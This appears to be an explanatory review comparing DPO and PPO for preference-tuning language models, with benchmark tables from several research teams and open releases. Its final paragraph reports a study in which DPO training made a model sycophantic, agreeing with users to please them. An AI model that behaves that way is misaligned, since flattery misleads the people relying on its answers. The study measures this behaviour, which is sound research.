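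The DPO runs also used test results, but as pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On CodeContest, the offline pairs came from the dataset and could look quite different from the model's own code. On APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem and labelled them with the tests. For many problems none of the five was correct, so the team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred program. The mismatch with the model's own code was therefore worst on the problems the model most needed to learn.

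A separate test on APPS supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues changed the reference model from the SFT model to the original Code Llama 13B, whose output was less like the preference data. DPO's average pass rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. PPO evidently suits this kind of task much better, at least for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, PPO didn't improve on SFT either, perhaps because a weaker model solves too few problems to learn much from its successes.

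### Five datasets and 11 benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues tested the algorithms on a wider range of skills. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant built on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same pairs from five datasets. In this comparison, PPO's reward model was the same size as the policy and learned only from those pairs. The prompts PPO used for sampling came from the same dataset.

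The evaluation covered 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The averages below give each category equal weight. The SFT model averaged 56.8. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
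| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO led on all five datasets, and the overall difference was statistically significant, but its lead was only 0.7 points on average and 0.1 on HH.

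PPO's gain in safety over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Volunteers there often preferred toxic responses, and DPO learned that preference more strongly than PPO did. On the other four datasets, models trained with the two algorithms were about equally safe.

PPO's advantage over DPO in coding is more consistent, but over half of it comes from DPO making the model worse. Averaged over the five datasets, PPO raised the SFT model's coding score from 45.1 to 46.4, while DPO lowered it to 43.5. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to work through reasoning and mathematics problems step by step without a prompt that showed them how.

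The tiny gap on HH seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues used a reward model and judges to assess the kind of quality that HH labels describe, whereas most of the 11 benchmarks test skills that HH hardly covers. Tülu 2 had also been through broad instruction training, which left less for HH to improve. PPO can therefore fit HH's preferences better without producing a noticeably more capable general assistant.

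### Preference data against algorithms

Ivison and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points, compared with the 0.7-point difference between PPO and DPO. Two versions of Chatbot Arena's data led to the lowest scores because training on them greatly reduced safety. Without them, the spread was still 4.8 points.

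Dataset size explains little of the difference in scores. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, and training on HH's 158,530 pairs gave 58.1. The type of label seems to matter more. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which rated each response on several qualities separately. Averaging those ratings to choose the preferred response gave the top score of 61.0, while using a single overall rating gave 60.3.

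HH was the best of the human-labelled sets, but the data that worked best for a general assistant were not labelled by humans. This doesn't show that people are worse labellers, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Given these results, a developer with limited time would probably gain more by testing another dataset than by replacing DPO with PPO.

Preference training, with or without reinforcement learning, barely affected factual knowledge. The 14 DPO models' factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's. Truthfulness and instruction following improved most, by more than 8 points with the best data.

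### How much a better reward model helps

PPO's reward model can be larger than the policy or be trained on additional data, options that offline DPO lacks. Ivison and colleagues tried both. They first used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, then trained the 13-billion-parameter policy against it with UltraFeedback's prompts. They trained the "mixed" reward models on UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

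| Reward model | Gain from best of 16 | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 | PPO, overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 points | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed | 7.3 points | 51.0% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 points | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed | 9.5 points | 51.5% | 31.6% | 61.8 |

The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback was much better at choosing responses, but using it in PPO raised the policy's overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly because of school mathematics (GSM8K). Extra training data raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with that model did slightly worse. Developers therefore can't judge a reward model by such tests alone.

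PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference pairs. Training on prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K to 62%, from 46% for the SFT model. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because it couldn't score the responses reliably. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't raise the overall average with any of the four reward models.

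The researchers repeated part of the work with Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. PPO scored higher than DPO with either reward model, although the researchers describe DPO as the better method here. In the fairest comparison, which uses the smaller reward model, PPO's lead is again under a point. When they used the broader mixture of prompts, PPO's average dropped to 58.9, below the SFT model, mostly because of lower reasoning scores. PPO's potential lead over DPO is small, and a poor choice of prompts can lower its average by several times that amount.

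### What developers of open models chose

Developers of closed models publish little about how they train their assistants. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO, but this refers to early versions and doesn't show what OpenAI and Anthropic use now. Developers of open models give more detail but rarely publish full results for the methods they rejected.

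Meta's researchers tried PPO for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, but chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions like a word limit. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between the two methods in instruction following. Meta gives no scores for its PPO runs, so it is hard to tell whether PPO did worse because of the algorithm itself or because of how it was tuned.

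Meta's version of DPO also differed from the basic offline method. The team ran several rounds and trained mainly on the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. This kept the pairs close to what the current policy would write. They left formatting tokens out of the loss, because the same tokens appear in both responses and the loss would otherwise push their probabilities up and down at once. They also added an SFT loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop those responses from becoming less likely.

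The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published more of its internal comparisons in *Tulu 3* (2024). The team trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback with several algorithms. One was length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens:

−log σ(β · [log ratio(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log ratio(y⁻) / |y⁻|])

In the earlier worked example, the preferred response had a log ratio of +2 over 20 tokens and the other had −3 over 25. The per-token averages are +0.10 and −0.12. With β = 5, which the team chose for its final models, the scaled difference is 1.1 and the loss is 0.29. The much larger β makes up for the smaller averages.

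| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model. But the team had tried more settings for it than for any other method, and its scores varied by more than 10 points. With β = 5 and the same learning rate, its average rose from 53.4 to 57.3 when the team cut training from three passes to one. The only ordinary DPO run used three passes, so ordinary DPO might also have improved with one. SimPO did poorly here and also trailed in Li's tests of small models, but the team tried only two settings for it, which is too few to rule it out.

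Later, the team compared PPO and DPO on a better mixture of pairs, using the same prompts for both and training PPO's reward model on DPO's pairs. PPO's best average was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work could well have raised PPO's score. They chose DPO for preference tuning because it was more economical.

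DPO still needed tuning. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, lowering the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.0000002 raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4 on one mixture of pairs but lowered it from 72.7 to 71.2 on another. Both differences are larger than the gap between PPO and DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

### Preferences and checkable answers

After DPO, the Tülu 3 team used PPO to train the model on mathematics problems and precise instructions, giving a reward of 10 when a program could verify the response and 0 otherwise. This method, which they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses the same objective as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking program. When they added a reward model's scores to the verified rewards, the results got worse.

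This kind of reinforcement learning has grown quickly since 2025, but that doesn't mean developers have returned to PPO for human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third type of reward that blurs the boundary between the two, in which a language model checks a response against a list of written criteria. The criteria can cover open-ended tasks with no single correct answer, but the reward again depends on a fallible judge.

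The Allen Institute combined preference tuning with reinforcement learning in its next models, Olmo 3. In the preference pairs for reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the dispreferred one. The developers used no human judgements for these pairs and assumed that the larger model's response was better.

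The dispreferred responses were essential. An early 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same responses, paired with the dispreferred ones, raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the preferred responses were no better than the examples the model had already imitated, so it could learn only from the contrast with worse responses.

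The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which tested it with even weaker data. The researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points, and DPO raised it by about a point more. Since the two algorithms produced similar gains, the contrast between the paired responses probably mattered more than the exact loss.

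The Olmo team also tested whether DPO is still worthwhile before reinforcement learning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, starting once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

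Combining DPO with reinforcement learning did best, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from each stage. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point gap between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence that either method is better. The two methods also used different information, since DPO used the larger Qwen3 model's reasoning while reinforcement learning used mainly correct answers.

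*Olmo 3* gives scores after each stage for the finished models, and these show a trade-off. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and the chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME, SFT | AIME, DPO | AIME, RL | Chat, SFT | Chat, DPO | Chat, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 7.2% | 20.4% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
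| Instruct 32B | 8.2% | 23.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Think 7B | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Think 32B | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

DPO improved both the mathematics and chat scores for every model. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics further but lowered the chat score for three of the four. The changes at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be mostly noise, but the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model lost almost 10 points. When the team extended reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME score rose to 78.1%, but its chat score fell back to 69.1%, the same as before DPO.

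The chat score fell even though the reinforcement learning data included general conversations scored by a language model. The drop can be larger without such variety. When a model was trained only on precise instructions, its chat score declined as it got better at following them.

### Open releases in 2026

One response to this trade-off is to tune on preferences last. Mistral trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with SFT, then GRPO, then online DPO (*Ministral 3*, 2026). The final stage substantially improved chat scores for the 8B and 14B models. The 3B model showed no clear gain on public benchmarks, but people preferred the DPO-tuned version in Mistral's internal tests, so the company released it.

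In Mistral's online DPO, a ranking model estimates the probability that each of the two sampled responses is better. The loss uses these probabilities as soft labels, as DP3O does, so an uncertain preference has less influence. A response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. For reasoning models, the developers remove the reasoning before ranking, so the preference applies only to the final answer.

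Mistral trained the non-reasoning models with SFT and online DPO, and reports that online DPO followed human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. It gives no figures for the offline runs, but the result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' experiments. Online DPO was especially useful for reducing endless responses, a fault that might never appear in a fixed dataset from other models.

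Three other open releases from the second half of 2026 also use DPO. *Jais 2* (2026) describes DPO on more than 200,000 pairs for an Arabic-centred family of models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports DPO after SFT for a Japanese family, with separate pairs for the two model sizes. In the Swiss family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), preference tuning comes after reinforcement learning, as it did at Mistral. The 8-billion-parameter model went straight to online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model had a stage of offline DPO first.

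| Model | Where preference tuning comes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO after SFT, over several rounds |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Length-normalised DPO, then PPO on checkable answers |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO, then a version of GRPO, mainly on checkable answers |
| Ministral 3 Instruct (2026) | Online DPO after SFT |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (2026) | GRPO, then online DPO |
| Jais 2 (2026) | DPO after SFT |
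| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Reinforcement learning, then offline DPO, then online DPO |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | DPO after SFT |

None of these developers used PPO to tune their final model on preferences. This is good evidence that DPO is practical and good enough for a competitive open model, but weaker evidence that it gives the best results, because most of the teams chose it without publishing a comparison, and the Tülu 3 team chose it partly to save compute.

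Models can also learn behavior from preference pairs that average scores don't show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users, going along with their views to please them. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained separately on two parts of the data, using the same loss but pairs built in different ways. Pairs that matched a strong Qwen3 model with a weak one produced more sycophancy than pairs that a GPT model had judged.
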